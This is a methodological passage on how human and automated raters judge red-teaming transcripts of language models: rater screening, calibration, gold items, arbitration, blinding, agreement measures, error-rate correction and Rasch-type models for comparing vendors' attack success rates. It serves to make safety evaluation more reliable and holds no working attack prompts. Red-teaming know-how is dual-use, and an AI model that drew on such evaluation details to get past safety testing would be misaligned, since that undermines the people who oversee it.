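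Weak raters can also pass a short test by chance. A candidate who is right 60% of the time has about a 25% chance of scoring at least 70% on a 20-item test, but only about a 2.5% chance on 100 items. If the vendor allows three attempts at the shorter test, with new items each time, the chance of passing at least once is 58%.

A test also measures how closely the candidate agrees with whoever wrote the answers, who in *MultiProSE* was one of the authors. On a contested topic, a client should have several people agree on the answers, including some from the groups the harm affects. Even then, passing the test doesn't guarantee that workers will agree with each other. In the common-law experiment, workers who had passed an entry test later agreed poorly.

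### Calibration rounds

In a calibration round, raters judge the same items separately and then discuss their differences before the main work begins. Testlio, a company that supplies crowds of software testers, recommends using items near the boundary between two labels. If all the raters reject an obviously dangerous response, the organiser learns little about how they would treat a doubtful one.

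Calibration rounds take up paid time for every rater, and the vendor has to repeat them when new people join or the policy changes. Calibration can also increase the differences between vendors. If each vendor calibrates its own raters, each may settle on its own standard, as the pairs in the common-law experiment did. The client can reduce this risk by holding joint sessions, or by approving every decision and sending it to all the vendors.

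The US National Institute of Standards and Technology included calibration in a pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which combined scripted prompts, red teaming and ordinary use. According to Amironesei's *The Role of Annotation in ARIA*, annotators receive training, apply the labels, then give feedback and calibrate. A second reviewer then checks the results, and staff document the process throughout.

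NIST (2025) published the labels from this pilot in two sets, one calibrated and one not. In the uncalibrated set, annotators answered "yes" 185 times when asked whether the application had violated its rules, "no" 445 times, and "unable to determine" 111 times. The calibrated set has 49 "yes" and 218 "no" answers. "Yes" therefore makes up 29% of the definite answers without calibration and 18% with it. Calibration may not explain the whole difference, because the calibrated set is much smaller and may cover different conversations. Counting "unable to determine" as no violation would also lower the uncalibrated figure to 25%.

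### Gold items

Raters who passed the test may later become careless, or drift towards a stricter or more lenient standard. Organisers can detect this by mixing gold items, whose answers experts have agreed on, into the ordinary work. *MultiProSE* added 100 gold texts to each round, told annotators about their mistakes, and discarded work that scored below 70%. The paper acknowledges that this took extra effort and lengthened the project.

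*You Are What You Annotate* (2023) describes a stricter check, which Leonardelli and colleagues used for a dataset of tweets. Every task contained a gold tweet, and the researchers threw out the whole task if the worker got it wrong. They also removed everything by workers whose overall accuracy on gold tweets was below 70%. The gold tweets were ones on which earlier annotators had all agreed. Such items are good for catching people who don't read, but they are probably too easy to show how a rater treats borderline cases. Gold items on contested topics can exclude a careful rater whose group sees a harm that the experts missed.

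When harm is rare, gold items can also fail to identify raters who miss it. If two of ten gold transcripts are harmful, a rater who misses half of all harmful transcripts will still label both correctly a quarter of the time. Adding more harmful gold items would help, but raters might notice them if most of the ordinary transcripts are safe.

A rater may get a gold item wrong because the instructions are unclear or the expert answer is mistaken. Appen, a company that runs a large annotation crowd, recommends using gold items both to calibrate safety raters and to find problems in the instructions. If most raters fail the same item, the client should check the policy and the expert answer before removing anyone.

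### Second ratings

The client needs at least two independent ratings on some transcripts to measure agreement. Rating only a share of the transcripts twice saves money, but the results may be imprecise. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time, 10% of the transcripts are harmful, and the client orders second ratings for 200 transcripts. The first rater will flag about 28 of the 200, and the second will confirm about two thirds of those flags. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the share of flags confirmed runs from about 48% to 84%.

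The client should choose the transcripts for a second rating at random from the whole set. A vendor might prefer to check only those that the first rater flagged, since these are the failures it will report, but second raters can then only remove false alarms, not find failures that the first rater missed. For example, the raters of hypothetical vendor B catch 70% of real failures and wrongly flag 2% of safe responses. If B reports only the failures that a second rater confirms, and the raters' errors are independent, its reported failure rate will fall from 8.8% to 4.9%, further below the true rate of 10%.

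### How STAR settled disagreements

In STAR, two raters graded each conversation on a four-point scale, with "probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't" as the middle grades. They also wrote explanations, ideally three to five sentences long, and could tick a box if they were unsure.

If the two ratings were at least two grades apart, the conversation went to a third person, the arbitrator. Arbitrators read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and reasons. Weidinger and colleagues chose them by the same criteria as the raters, so medical professionals, for example, arbitrated medical conversations. The researchers asked arbitrators for an honest opinion and assured them that the raters would not learn of their decision. They kept the arbitrator's rating alongside the two earlier ones.

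Weidinger and colleagues don't report how many conversations went to arbitration or how much it changed the results. They told participants in the instructions to expect arbitration requests "rarely". The agreement figures also suggest an upper limit on the share of conversations arbitrated. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50 for the four grades and 0.47 when the researchers reduced them to "broken" and "not broken". With two labels, random pairs of ratings disagree at most half the time, so an alpha of 0.47 implies opposite verdicts on at most about 27% of conversations (0.53 × 0.5). Ratings two grades apart always imply opposite verdicts, so arbitrators probably saw no more than about that share.

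Arbitration has a clearer effect on the policy. In the vast majority of cases the researchers examined, arbitrators partly agreed with both raters. Their explanations often identified the disputed word, such as "promotes" when a story describes a stereotype, or "dangerous" when the activity is bull riding. A client could turn these explanations into decided cases for the next version of the policy.

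The two-grade threshold misses some relevant disagreements if the client wants a yes-or-no success rate. Suppose one rater chooses "probably broke the rule" and the other "probably didn't". They disagree about whether the attack succeeded, but their ratings are only one grade apart, so nobody arbitrates. The client would need a further rule for these cases. Arbitration also can't correct a mistake that both raters make. The client should leave arbitrators' ratings out when calculating inter-rater reliability, because arbitrators have read the raters' arguments.

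Participants in STAR spent 1,614 hours on attacks and 1,622 hours on ratings, including arbitration. Collecting only one rating per conversation would have cut the total paid hours by roughly a quarter, but left no way to measure agreement.

### Hiding the model, the vendor and the attacker

Raters who know which model wrote a response may judge it by the model's reputation. Blinding removes the names of the model, the vendor and the attacker from each transcript, as well as any earlier verdict. Shuffling transcripts from different sources also helps, because a rater who gets them in batches can guess that each batch has one origin.

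Someone has to prepare these transcripts, and blinding can still fail if a model names itself or has a recognisable style. Cutting passages that reveal the model might remove evidence that the rater needs. Researchers can check the blinding by asking raters to guess which model wrote each response. If raters are right much more often than chance, the blinding hasn't worked.

Raters have to see a transcript's language to judge it, and it may be worth showing them other information too. STAR's raters saw the rule that the attacker had tried to break, which made the question precise but may have led them to expect a failure. Mixing in ordinary conversations would show whether raters flag harmless exchanges too readily, though the client would have to pay for the extra ratings.

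The phone-agent study by Tang and colleagues blinded its raters, but the joint exercise by government institutes did not. Neither had the same people rate the same responses with and without names, so we can't tell from them how much blinding changes a success rate.

### Separating attackers from raters

Attackers want their attacks to succeed, especially if they are paid for success. For ARIA, NIST planned to have professional assessors, rather than the attackers, annotate the output of all its tests. STAR let the same people attack, rate and arbitrate, but never showed anyone the same conversation twice. Of its 313 participants, 225 attacked the model and 286 rated or arbitrated, so at least 198 did both. Because the researchers paid for time, these participants had no financial reason to favour fellow attackers.

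Separating raters from attackers can lose information, because an attacker may know things that the transcript doesn't show, such as what a coded phrase was meant to achieve. STAR preserved some of this knowledge by collecting the attackers' own first verdicts. NIST used a questionnaire to ask attackers how many attacks they had tried, how many had succeeded, and how often a failure was obvious. Answers like these can help raters and analysts without deciding the result.

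When one vendor supplies both the attackers and the raters, using different people for each role may not make the ratings independent. If the vendor's next contract depends on finding many failures, both groups have the same reason to report them. In a language with few available workers, attackers and raters may also know each other. A client can address both problems by having another organisation rate at least a random sample of the transcripts.

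### Hours and wellbeing

Raters may spend hours reading abuse, threats or instructions for violence. Weidinger and colleagues designed STAR so that participants could rest and opt out, and paid them at least the local living wage. Participants spent about ten hours on the exercise on average. Full-time staff at a vendor would work that many hours in less than two days, so they probably need stricter limits on exposure.

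Shorter hours mean that a project needs more raters, and each new rater needs training and may be stricter or more lenient than the others. The option to skip transcripts protects raters only if they aren't penalised for using it. It can leave the most distressing transcripts unrated, so the vendor should pass these to another willing rater and report how many remain unrated.

NIST's pilot avoided much of the problem by testing harmless substitutes. In one task, attackers tried to get an application to reveal the ending of a television series, which stood in for private or dangerous information. The drawback is that the results may not apply to such information, because a model may reveal the ending of a series much more readily than instructions for making a weapon.

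### When agreement becomes the target

Many of these controls tend to raise agreement, so a client may be tempted to put a minimum kappa in the contract. Vendors offer such targets. Argos Multilingual's *Inter-Annotator Agreement* advertises programmes "designed around agreement thresholds" and lists safety work among their uses. The dangers described here are inferred from the incentives these targets create, not from evidence that anyone manipulates them.

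A rater whose pay or position depends on matching colleagues has a reason to guess their answers. Suppose 30% of a pool considers a certain kind of joke harmful. If everyone answers honestly, two randomly chosen raters will agree on such a joke 58% of the time. If the minority learns to answer like the majority, agreement will rise to 100%, and the client will not learn that 30% of the pool considers the joke harmful.

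A vendor can also reach the target without changing how anyone rates, by letting raters confer before they submit or by choosing easy transcripts for the second ratings. Röttger and colleagues note that datasets made up of clear hate and clear non-hate can have very high agreement even with minimal guidelines.

Another way to raise agreement is to delete the disagreements. In the earlier example of 100 attempts with three raters each, all three saw harm in 20 attempts and none saw it in 55. Discarding the 25 split cases would leave 75 attempts, perfect agreement and a success rate of 27%. That rate would look plausible, but it would exclude the hardest cases. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* found that 9% of the publications it reviewed reported some form of filtering by agreement.

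Low agreement is still a useful warning when raters are applying a rule, because it suggests that the rule is unclear or that they need more training. When raters are giving their own views, low agreement may only show that opinion is divided, so requiring a minimum level of agreement makes little sense. In either case, a client can pay for completed work and time, wait until the first ratings are in to choose which transcripts get a second rating, and check accuracy with gold items.

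### What official guidance covers

International standards bodies are still working on guidance for red teaming. In April 2025, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission registered a technical specification on the subject, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, whose planned scope includes procedures for documenting and reporting findings. The German standards body DIN still listed it as a project in August 2026.

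Another planned part, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, covers assessing the quality of systems that generate text, including how to interpret results and document the work. Neither scope mentions agreement between raters. TS 42119-2 is already published, but it is a general overview of testing AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025).

NIST's pilot report is more useful as a model, though it describes one exercise and is not a standard. It prints the instructions to attackers, their questionnaire, and the number of annotators and annotations for each type of question. It also warns readers not to compare its example scores for three applications, because each application had a different task.

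The NIST report defines a violation as an application either releasing prohibited content or withholding permitted content. A reader who took the resulting figures for an ordinary attack success rate would therefore count some excessive caution as dangerous behaviour.

### What the contract and the report should state

The contract should secure the information that the published report will need, because a vendor may not have kept it otherwise.

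| Subject | In the vendor's contract | In the published report |
|---|---|---|
| Harm policy | Version, jurisdiction, and who decides new cases | The version used, with the decided cases |
| Question to raters | Own view or application of a rule | The exact wording |
| Brief | Instructions, examples, time limits and permitted tools | The full text, apart from details that would help real attackers |
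| Tries | The limit per goal, and a log of every try | Tries per goal, and whether the rate counts attempts or goals |
| Attackers | Minimum number, and a cap on each person's share | Number of attackers, and how many attempts each made |
| Raters | Minimum number per language, and notice of replacements | Number per language, what they could see, and how many also attacked |
| Ratings per transcript | Number, choice of transcripts for second ratings, and arbitration rule | The same, with the number of cases arbitrated and verdicts changed |
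| Missing data | A log of skipped transcripts and removed raters | The numbers, with results before and after removals |
| Agreement | A coefficient chosen in advance, with no bonus attached | The coefficient, its confidence interval and the counts behind it |
| Individual ratings | Delivery of every rating under an anonymous rater code | The unmerged ratings, or access for independent researchers |
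| Results | Labels for language and type of harm on every attempt | Successes and attempts for each language and type of harm |

Several of these entries follow the advice James collects from the literature on agreement, which is to report confidence intervals, the rater design, missing data and how common each label is. The unmerged ratings are probably the most valuable item for comparing vendors, because a reader can apply the same combining rule to every vendor's ratings.

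Publishing everything is risky. Transcripts may contain personal data or working attacks, and readers might identify a rater from a small language community by a few demographic details. But a table of ratings with anonymous codes and no transcripts is usually enough to recalculate the agreement and the success rate.

Results broken down by language and type of harm should be reported with their counts. If a vendor spreads 1,000 attempts evenly over ten languages and five types of harm, each combination gets 20 attempts. Four successes out of 20 give a rate of 20%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 44%. The interval is this wide even if every attempt came from a different attacker.

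## Putting different vendors on one scale

Suppose vendor A tests one model and reports an attack success rate of 18.5%, while vendor B tests another and reports 8.8%. The model B tested may be safer, B's raters may be more lenient, or B's attackers may be less skilled. In the usual design, each vendor sees only its own transcripts, so all three explanations fit the figures equally well.

### Shared transcripts and a shared model

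The simplest way to link two pools of raters is to have both rate the same set of transcripts, called an anchor set. If vendor A's raters flag 40% of the anchors and vendor B's flag 25%, the difference can't come from the model, because both pools read the same responses. Anchors need an agreed answer for only one of the methods below, unlike the gold items that organisers use to screen raters.

The client should mix anchor transcripts unmarked into the ordinary work so that raters treat them like any others. The set should cover several models, attackers and kinds of harm, and include borderline cases, where rater pools are most likely to differ. Every batch needs some anchors because vendors replace raters and raters' standards shift over time.

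An anchor set does not test the vendors' attackers, because its attacks are already written. To compare attackers, the client can have every vendor attack the same reference model with the same brief and number of tries. The model must not change between tests, so a downloadable model with fixed settings is safer than a commercial service that its developer may update.

| What the vendors share | What the client can separate |
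|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
| Anchor transcripts | Rater severity from the model's behaviour |
| A reference model | The combined effect of attackers and raters from the model's behaviour |
| Both | Attackers, raters and the model's behaviour |
| Bilingual raters, with anchors in two languages | Rater severity from the effects of translation |

Vendors do not all have to rate the same anchors. If vendors A and B rate one set and vendors B and C rate another, B links A to C, but the uncertainty of the two links adds up.

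### Agreement between pools

Once two pools have rated the same anchors, the client can check whether members of different pools agree as well as members of the same pool. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, extend Cohen's kappa for this purpose. Their cross-kappa is

κₓ = 1 − *d*ₒ / *d*ₑ

where *d*ₒ is the average disagreement between a rater from one pool and a rater from the other on the same item, and *d*ₑ is their average disagreement when the items are paired at random. It allows the pools to use the labels at different rates and to have different numbers of raters, and a weighted version handles missing ratings.

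A hard task can by itself produce a low cross-kappa, since raters who barely agree within their own pool can't agree much with raters in another. Wong and colleagues therefore divide cross-kappa by √(κ_A × κ_B), where κ_A and κ_B are the agreement within each pool. The result, normalised cross-kappa, should be about 1 if the second pool replicates the first perfectly.

They tried this on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest watched the same videos on the same platform and chose from 31 labels. The table shows five comparisons.

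| Label | Cities compared | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.60 and 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Sadness | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contemplation | Kuala Lumpur and Budapest | 0.75 and 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Contentment | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

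Raters in Mexico City hardly agreed with each other on "awe", but they agreed almost as much with raters in Budapest. The result for "contentment" is worrying because raters within each city agreed fairly well, yet a rater's choice in one city did not help predict a rater's choice in the other. Raters in the two cities may have read the faces differently or understood the word differently.

These results come from ratings of facial expressions, so they don't show how often pools of safety raters would diverge so completely. But the method transfers easily to safety ratings. Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted annotators rerate a random sample of a crowd's work, with at least two ratings per item. If the crowd agrees internally much more than the trusted group does, its members may be colluding, or its guidelines may be too simple.

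Cross-kappa has two weaknesses for red teaming. Its inventors acknowledge that its behaviour when one label is rare still needs study. It also falls when pools differ only in their threshold for flagging a transcript. In the earlier extreme case, each vendor's raters agree perfectly with one another. If the 88 transcripts that B flags are all among the 185 that A flags, the two pools could rank the transcripts in the same order of harm, but normalised cross-kappa is only 0.60.

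The direction of the disagreements is more informative. In that case, A flags 97 transcripts that B passes, and B flags none that A passes, so A is simply more severe. If each pool consistently flagged about 50 transcripts that the other passed, they would probably have different ideas of harm.

### Correcting for known error rates

If experts have agreed on the right answer for each anchor, the client can measure each pool's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), and use them to correct its success rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for the reported rate gives

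*a* = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Vendor A's raters have a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10, so its 18.5% becomes (0.185 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 10%. Vendor B's raters have a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.02, so its 8.8% becomes (0.088 − 0.02) / 0.68, also 10%. The apparent gap between the two models came entirely from differences in the raters' error rates.

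The client has to estimate the error rates from a limited number of anchors. With 50 harmful anchors, B's TPR of 0.70 has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 0.065. An error in the TPR shifts the corrected rate by *a* / (TPR − FPR) times its size, here 0.15. An error in the FPR shifts it by (1 − *a*) / (TPR − FPR) times its size, here 1.32. The FPR has the larger effect because most of the transcripts are safe, and any safe transcript can produce a false alarm. The table assumes one independent verdict per transcript.

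| Estimate for vendor B | Based on | Standard error, in percentage points | Effect on the corrected rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR of 70% | 50 harmful anchors | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| FPR of 2% | 50 harmless anchors | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Reported rate of 8.8% | 1,000 attempts | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| All three together | | | 3.1 |

B's corrected rate of 10% therefore has a 95% interval from about 4% to 16%. A's interval is wider, from about 1% to 19%, because its raters raise more false alarms. If the errors of the two pools are unrelated, the estimated gap between the corrected rates is zero, give or take 11 percentage points. The correction has removed a false gap of ten points, but the remaining uncertainty is large enough that a real gap of that size could go undetected.

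Here, adding harmless anchors reduces the uncertainty in the gap more than adding harmful ones. Increasing the harmless anchors from 50 to 500, while keeping 50 harmful ones, reduces it to about five points either way. It would still be almost 11 points if the 500 were harmful and only 50 were harmless. But using 550 anchors increases the number of ratings in a project with 1,000 attempts by more than half.

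Small anchor sets can also cause less obvious errors. B's raters have a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 harmless anchors. If that happened, the client would take their FPR to be zero and correct B's 8.8% to 12.6%. And if A reported 8% for a very safe model, the correction would give −2.4%, which the client could only treat as "close to zero".

The anchors also have to be as hard to judge as the vendor's own transcripts. If they are more obviously harmful, B's raters might catch 90% of them while still catching only 70% of the failures in their ordinary work. The corrected rate would then be 7.7% instead of 10%. Experts can be wrong too, but if both vendors' rates are based on the same expert answers, the rates at least estimate the same thing.

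Once the raters' errors are removed, results on the reference model can show differences between attackers. Suppose A reports 35.5% on the reference model and B reports 15.6%. The correction turns these into 30% and 20%, so the odds of success are about 1.7 times as high for A's attackers. If B's corrected rate on another model is 10%, A's attackers would presumably reach about 16%. This estimate assumes the odds ratio is the same on both models, which is doubtful if A's attackers are good at a trick that works only on the reference model.

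### Estimating errors without correct answers

Experts are expensive, and on contested topics they may not agree. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a way of doing without them in *Maximum likelihood estimation of observer error-rates using the EM algorithm* (1979). Homan and colleagues cite it as an approach to ratings that depend on both the rater and the content. For yes-or-no verdicts, it works as follows:

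1. Take the majority verdict on each transcript as a provisional answer.
2. Use these answers to estimate the share of harmful transcripts and each pool's TPR and FPR.
3. Use those estimates to calculate the probability that each transcript is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the provisional answers, until the estimates stop changing.

Step 3 gives more weight to reliable pools. If 10% of the transcripts are harmful and the pools have the error rates of A and B, a transcript that both flag has a 97% chance of being harmful. The chance is 24% if only A flags it and 18% if only B does.

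Two pools are too few for this method. Their verdicts on a transcript can combine in four ways, which gives three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: the share of harmful transcripts and two error rates for each pool. Three pools give seven proportions and seven unknowns, which is just enough. Two pools would also be enough if both rated two anchor sets with different shares of harmful transcripts, one from a weak model and one from a strong one. That gives six proportions and six unknowns, provided each pool's error rates are the same on both sets.

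The method also assumes that the pools make their mistakes independently. If three vendors all overlook the same coded insult, their verdicts match, and the method classes the insult as harmless and all three vendors as accurate. Its answers are a weighted consensus, so if only one vendor's raters recognise a local slur, their correct verdict raises that vendor's estimated FPR.

### Separating severity from harmfulness

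Researchers who study essay marking have long faced the problem of strict and lenient examiners. Their standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in 1989 as an extension of Georg Rasch's model for tests. Adapted to yes-or-no verdicts in red teaming, it is

log [*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *m* + *g* + *s*

where *P* is the probability that a rater calls a response harmful, *m* describes how prone the model is to harmful responses, *g* how easily the goal provokes them, and *s* how severe the rater is. For graded ratings, another term sets the threshold between each grade and the next. (Papers on this model often use "severity" in the opposite sense when a high rating means more harm, so a severe rater is one who is slow to flag.)

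The terms add up in log-odds, not percentages. As a simplified example, suppose A's raters flag 40% of the anchors and B's flag 25%, and that all the anchors are equally borderline. The odds of a flag are 2 to 3 for A and 1 to 3 for B, so A's severity doubles the odds. Suppose A then reports 20% on its model, whose responses are also all equally borderline. B's raters would have halved those odds from 1 to 4 to 1 to 8, or about 11%. If B reports 15% on its own model, A's model is probably better despite its higher reported rate.

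*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) demonstrates this at full scale with a public dataset of hate speech. More than 11,000 people had answered ten questions about social media comments, ranging from milder features such as disrespect to calls for genocide. A reference set of 70 comments, each with more than 200 ratings, fixed the original scale. To place new raters on that scale, Sachdeva and Boudol kept the estimates from the human ratings for the comments and questions, and estimated only the new raters' severity and their thresholds between grades.

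Their new raters were nine language models, but a client could place a vendor's pool on the scale in the same way. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median human. To test whether one severity figure per rater was enough, the researchers added a term for each combination of rater and question, and 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. The language models were especially likely to label a comment "hate speech" but less likely to rate it as dehumanising people or calling for violence. Their severity also depended on which group a comment targeted, with 82 of 126 such terms significant. A client should run the same check on vendors, because a pool could be strict about religion and lenient about drugs.

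Severity also depends on the questionnaire. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, most of the models became less likely to flag. For the four models with a significant change, the odds of moving up a grade fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. People may react differently from models, but if two vendors rate the same anchors with different forms, any effect of the forms will look like a difference between raters.

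Rasch models can reveal faults that agreement coefficients miss. On a working scale, each higher grade should require a more harmful comment. For the question about violence, the language models' thresholds were out of order, even though Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes other checks, including the size of the prediction errors and whether the model can tell the items apart precisely enough. But it fitted human and automated raters separately, so their severities aren't on one scale until the two fits are linked.

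Adjusting scores for judge severity can change a ranking. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of chatbots as emotional companions, used three automated judges. In English, the most lenient and most severe judges differed by 0.95 points, with an average score of about 7.7. One chatbot ranked first by plain average, third after an adjustment for severity, and second in the final ranking. In Chinese, the gap between the same judges was 0.61 points, too small to distort the top of the ranking. A severity estimate from one language may therefore be wrong in another, even for the same judge.

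Ordinary many-facet models also assume that a rater is equally severe with everyone and at all times. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls this assumption potentially unrealistic and proposes a more flexible model. A more flexible model needs more shared ratings, which vendors will probably charge for.

### Dividing the variance among attackers, raters and languages

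A client planning the next exercise can use multilevel models to estimate which source of variation matters most. Homan and colleagues fitted such models to more than 100,000 safety ratings. The simplest included only a separate effect for each rater and each conversation. When the published figures are converted back to the model's own scale, differences between raters account for about 28% of the variance, nearly as much as the 32% from differences between conversations. Everything else accounts for the remaining 40%.

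By the same figures, the average rater would call about 27% of conversations unsafe, with a standard deviation between raters of about 18 percentage points. If a client drew two pools of three raters at random from this population and had everyone rate every conversation, the gap between the pools' rates would have a standard deviation of about 15 points, compared with about 5 points for pools of 30. Small pools can produce very different success rates even without any difference in training, country or policy.

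The dataset also contains something close to a large anchor set. Two pools of 96 raters, drawn from the United States and India, judged the same 990 conversations, and 13 people belonged to both. In the model that adjusted for demographics, the second pool was slightly less inclined to call conversations unsafe, by about a fifth of the standard deviation between individual raters. This small difference is encouraging for large pools, but both pools worked for the same project, and two competing vendors could differ much more.

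Generalizability theory uses such variance estimates to plan better studies. The analyst estimates how much of the variance comes from each source, such as attackers, raters and languages, then calculates how precise the result would be with a different number of each. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay scoring, cites Robert Brennan's 2001 book on the theory.

For example, suppose the standard deviation is 13 points for attackers' long-run success rates and 18 points for raters' flagging rates. With 20 attackers and 5 raters, these two sources of variation give the vendor's success rate a standard error of √(13²/20 + 18²/5), or 8.6 points. Hiring 20 more attackers would reduce it only to 8.3 points, while hiring 5 more raters would reduce it to 6.4.

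These methods can separate sources of variance only if the study design allows it, so they don't help when each language has its own raters. The models can also be hard to fit. Homan and colleagues report that their largest models took days to run unless they spread the work over several processors, and that the fitting procedure relatively often fails to converge.

### Anchors in two languages

Raters who share no language can't read the same anchors, so someone has to translate the anchors. A translation may make a response sound milder, and a pool of raters who read the milder version will look lenient. Test designers face the same problem when they translate an exam, so they check for differential item functioning, which means that people of equal ability do better on a question in one language than in the other.

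Several tests check for this. The Mantel–Haenszel method groups people by total score, compares the two languages within each group, and combines the results. Logistic regression predicts the answer from the total score and checks whether adding the language improves the prediction. Lord's chi-square fits a curve relating ability to the chance of success for each language and tests whether the curves differ.

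In an anchor set, the transcripts are like exam questions and the raters are like the people taking the exam. Suppose we compare only raters who flag about 40% of the anchors overall, and 60% of the English raters flag a particular transcript but only 20% of the Korean raters flag its translation. The client should probably drop that anchor.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, applied this approach to models instead of raters. They sent 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of commercial models, ten times each. In their model, the log-odds of a safe response are

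*α*ᵢ [(*θ*ⱼ + *δ*ⱼʟ) − (*β*ᵢ + *γ*ʟ + *τ*ᵢʟ)]

with these terms:

- *θ*ⱼ is the general safety of model *j*, and *δ*ⱼʟ adjusts it for language *L*;
- *β*ᵢ is how hard prompt *i* is to handle safely in English;
- *γ*ʟ is the extra difficulty of the language for all prompts;
- *τ*ᵢʟ is the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language;
- *α*ᵢ is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

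The study therefore separates the difficulty of a prompt from the safety of a model, which a raw success rate cannot do, but its formula has no term for the rater. One language model, GPT-5.2, judged all the responses. If it was more lenient in Bengali than in English, this would appear in the formula as a property of the models or the prompts. Two human evaluators checked 30 responses per language, and their average kappa with GPT-5.2 ranged from 0.73 in Bengali to 1 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili. Because they checked so few responses and used Google Translate instead of native speakers for most languages, they could easily have missed a moderate bias.

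A standard procedure for choosing anchors, which repeatedly removes suspect items, left none because a prompt could behave alike in English and Thai but differently in English and Swahili. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the 40 prompts that differed least across languages by Lord's chi-square. These anchors were still not fully equivalent across languages. When the team checked them with logistic regression, the average anchor behaved differently from English in three of the nine other languages, compared with 5.6 for the other candidates.

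A simulation shows that this kind of selection breaks down when prompts shift in the same direction across languages. Half of the simulated prompts behaved differently across languages, and the goal was to find 40 good anchors. When the shifts went equally in both directions, only 4% of the chosen anchors were bad. When every shifted prompt became harder in the other languages, 60% were bad, which is worse than picking at random. The method selects items that behave like the majority, so it can't detect a change that affects most of them in the same way, such as a translator softening nearly every anchor.

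Human reviewers can catch some problems that statistics miss. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali compared 945 prompts with the English originals and found 40 translations poor or unintelligible and notable problems in another 66. One prompt about hot-wiring a car had become a question about warming it up. The reviewers also examined 30 accurate translations that behaved very differently from the English. They found that 12 of these contained a concept foreign to the culture or seemed more or less threatening than the original. An American social security number, for example, means little to many readers elsewhere. Overall, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*.

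The results also show that a client shouldn't attribute every gap between languages to translation or raters. In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model was least safe in English. Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the prompts in English but only 12.3% in Bengali, and a check found that failure to understand the prompts could not explain the difference. A shared reference model therefore can't put results from vendors who work in different languages on one scale, because its safety may change with the language.

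Bilingual raters offer a more direct link. Suppose the English pool flags 30% of the English anchors and the Korean pool flags 18% of the translations. Suppose also that bilingual raters flag 30% of the English versions and 24% of the Korean ones. If the bilingual raters apply one standard in both languages, about half of the 12-point gap comes from the translation and half from the Korean pool's greater leniency. Each bilingual rater should see only one version of each transcript, chosen at random, so that nobody can repeat their verdict on the other version.

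The assumption that bilingual raters apply a single standard to both languages is hard to verify. They may find an insult more offensive in their first language, or apply Korean norms to Korean text and American norms to English text. They may also have lived abroad and differ from the people in either pool. No published red-teaming exercise seems to have used bilingual raters to link two vendors' pools, and the native speakers in Zhang's study compared prompts, not how harshly two groups of raters score.

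### When the pools have different ideas of harm

Every method that adjusts a rate assumes that the pools judge the same thing with different strictness or accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues require a common success criterion for the same reason. If one pool judges whether a response is offensive and another judges whether it is useful to a criminal, adding a constant to one pool's ratings won't turn them into the other's.

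Correcting for error rates can then widen the gap between pools. Suppose pool A flags every response that gives a warning and then helps with a crime, but only 40% of stories that contain stereotypes. Pool B does the reverse. The harmful anchors are split evenly between the two kinds, so both pools have a TPR of 0.70, and neither raises any false alarms. Both pools rate a new model that fails in 10% of attempts, always by writing a story that contains stereotypes. A reports 4%, which the correction raises to 5.7%. B reports the correct rate of 10%, which the correction raises to 14.3%. The gap grows from 6 points to 8.6.

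The client could avoid this by estimating error rates separately for each kind of harm. But with five kinds, and 50 harmful and 500 harmless anchors for each, the client would need 2,750 anchors, which is more transcripts than most projects have. Separate estimates also work only for disagreements that the client has thought to look for.

A common scale also assumes that harm is roughly one quantity. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on AI models and found that models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused others. The main factor in their data was 7.4 times as strong as the next, but in a second dataset it was only 3.3 times as strong, barely above their minimum of 3. This result is about models' refusals, and people's views of harm may well vary along more dimensions. For example, a rater can be strict about blasphemy and relaxed about profanity for reasons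 unrelated to their overall strictness.

If the anchors show such a division, the client can decide which idea of harm the policy should use, retrain both pools and have them rate the anchors again. When both ideas are legitimate, as with two countries' views of blasphemy, the client should publish a separate rate for each and not rank the models across the two pools.

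## Automated judges as a common rater

Anchor sets and bilingual raters are expensive, so a client may prefer to have one language model rate every vendor's transcripts. An automated judge costs little per transcript and applies the same written policy to all of them. If the policy changes, the client can also have the judge rate old transcripts again, which few clients could afford with human raters.

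### What a common judge removes

A common judge removes the differences in severity between pools of raters. Suppose vendors A and B each test a model with a true failure rate of 10%, and their own raters report rates of 18.5% and 8.8%. A judge that catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of safe responses would give a rate of 12.5% for both models. That figure is too high, but the client would correctly conclude that the models are equally safe.

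This works only if the judge's error rates are the same for both vendors. If B works in Japanese, and the judge detects only half of the real failures in Japanese, B's rate falls to 9.5% and its model looks safer than A's.

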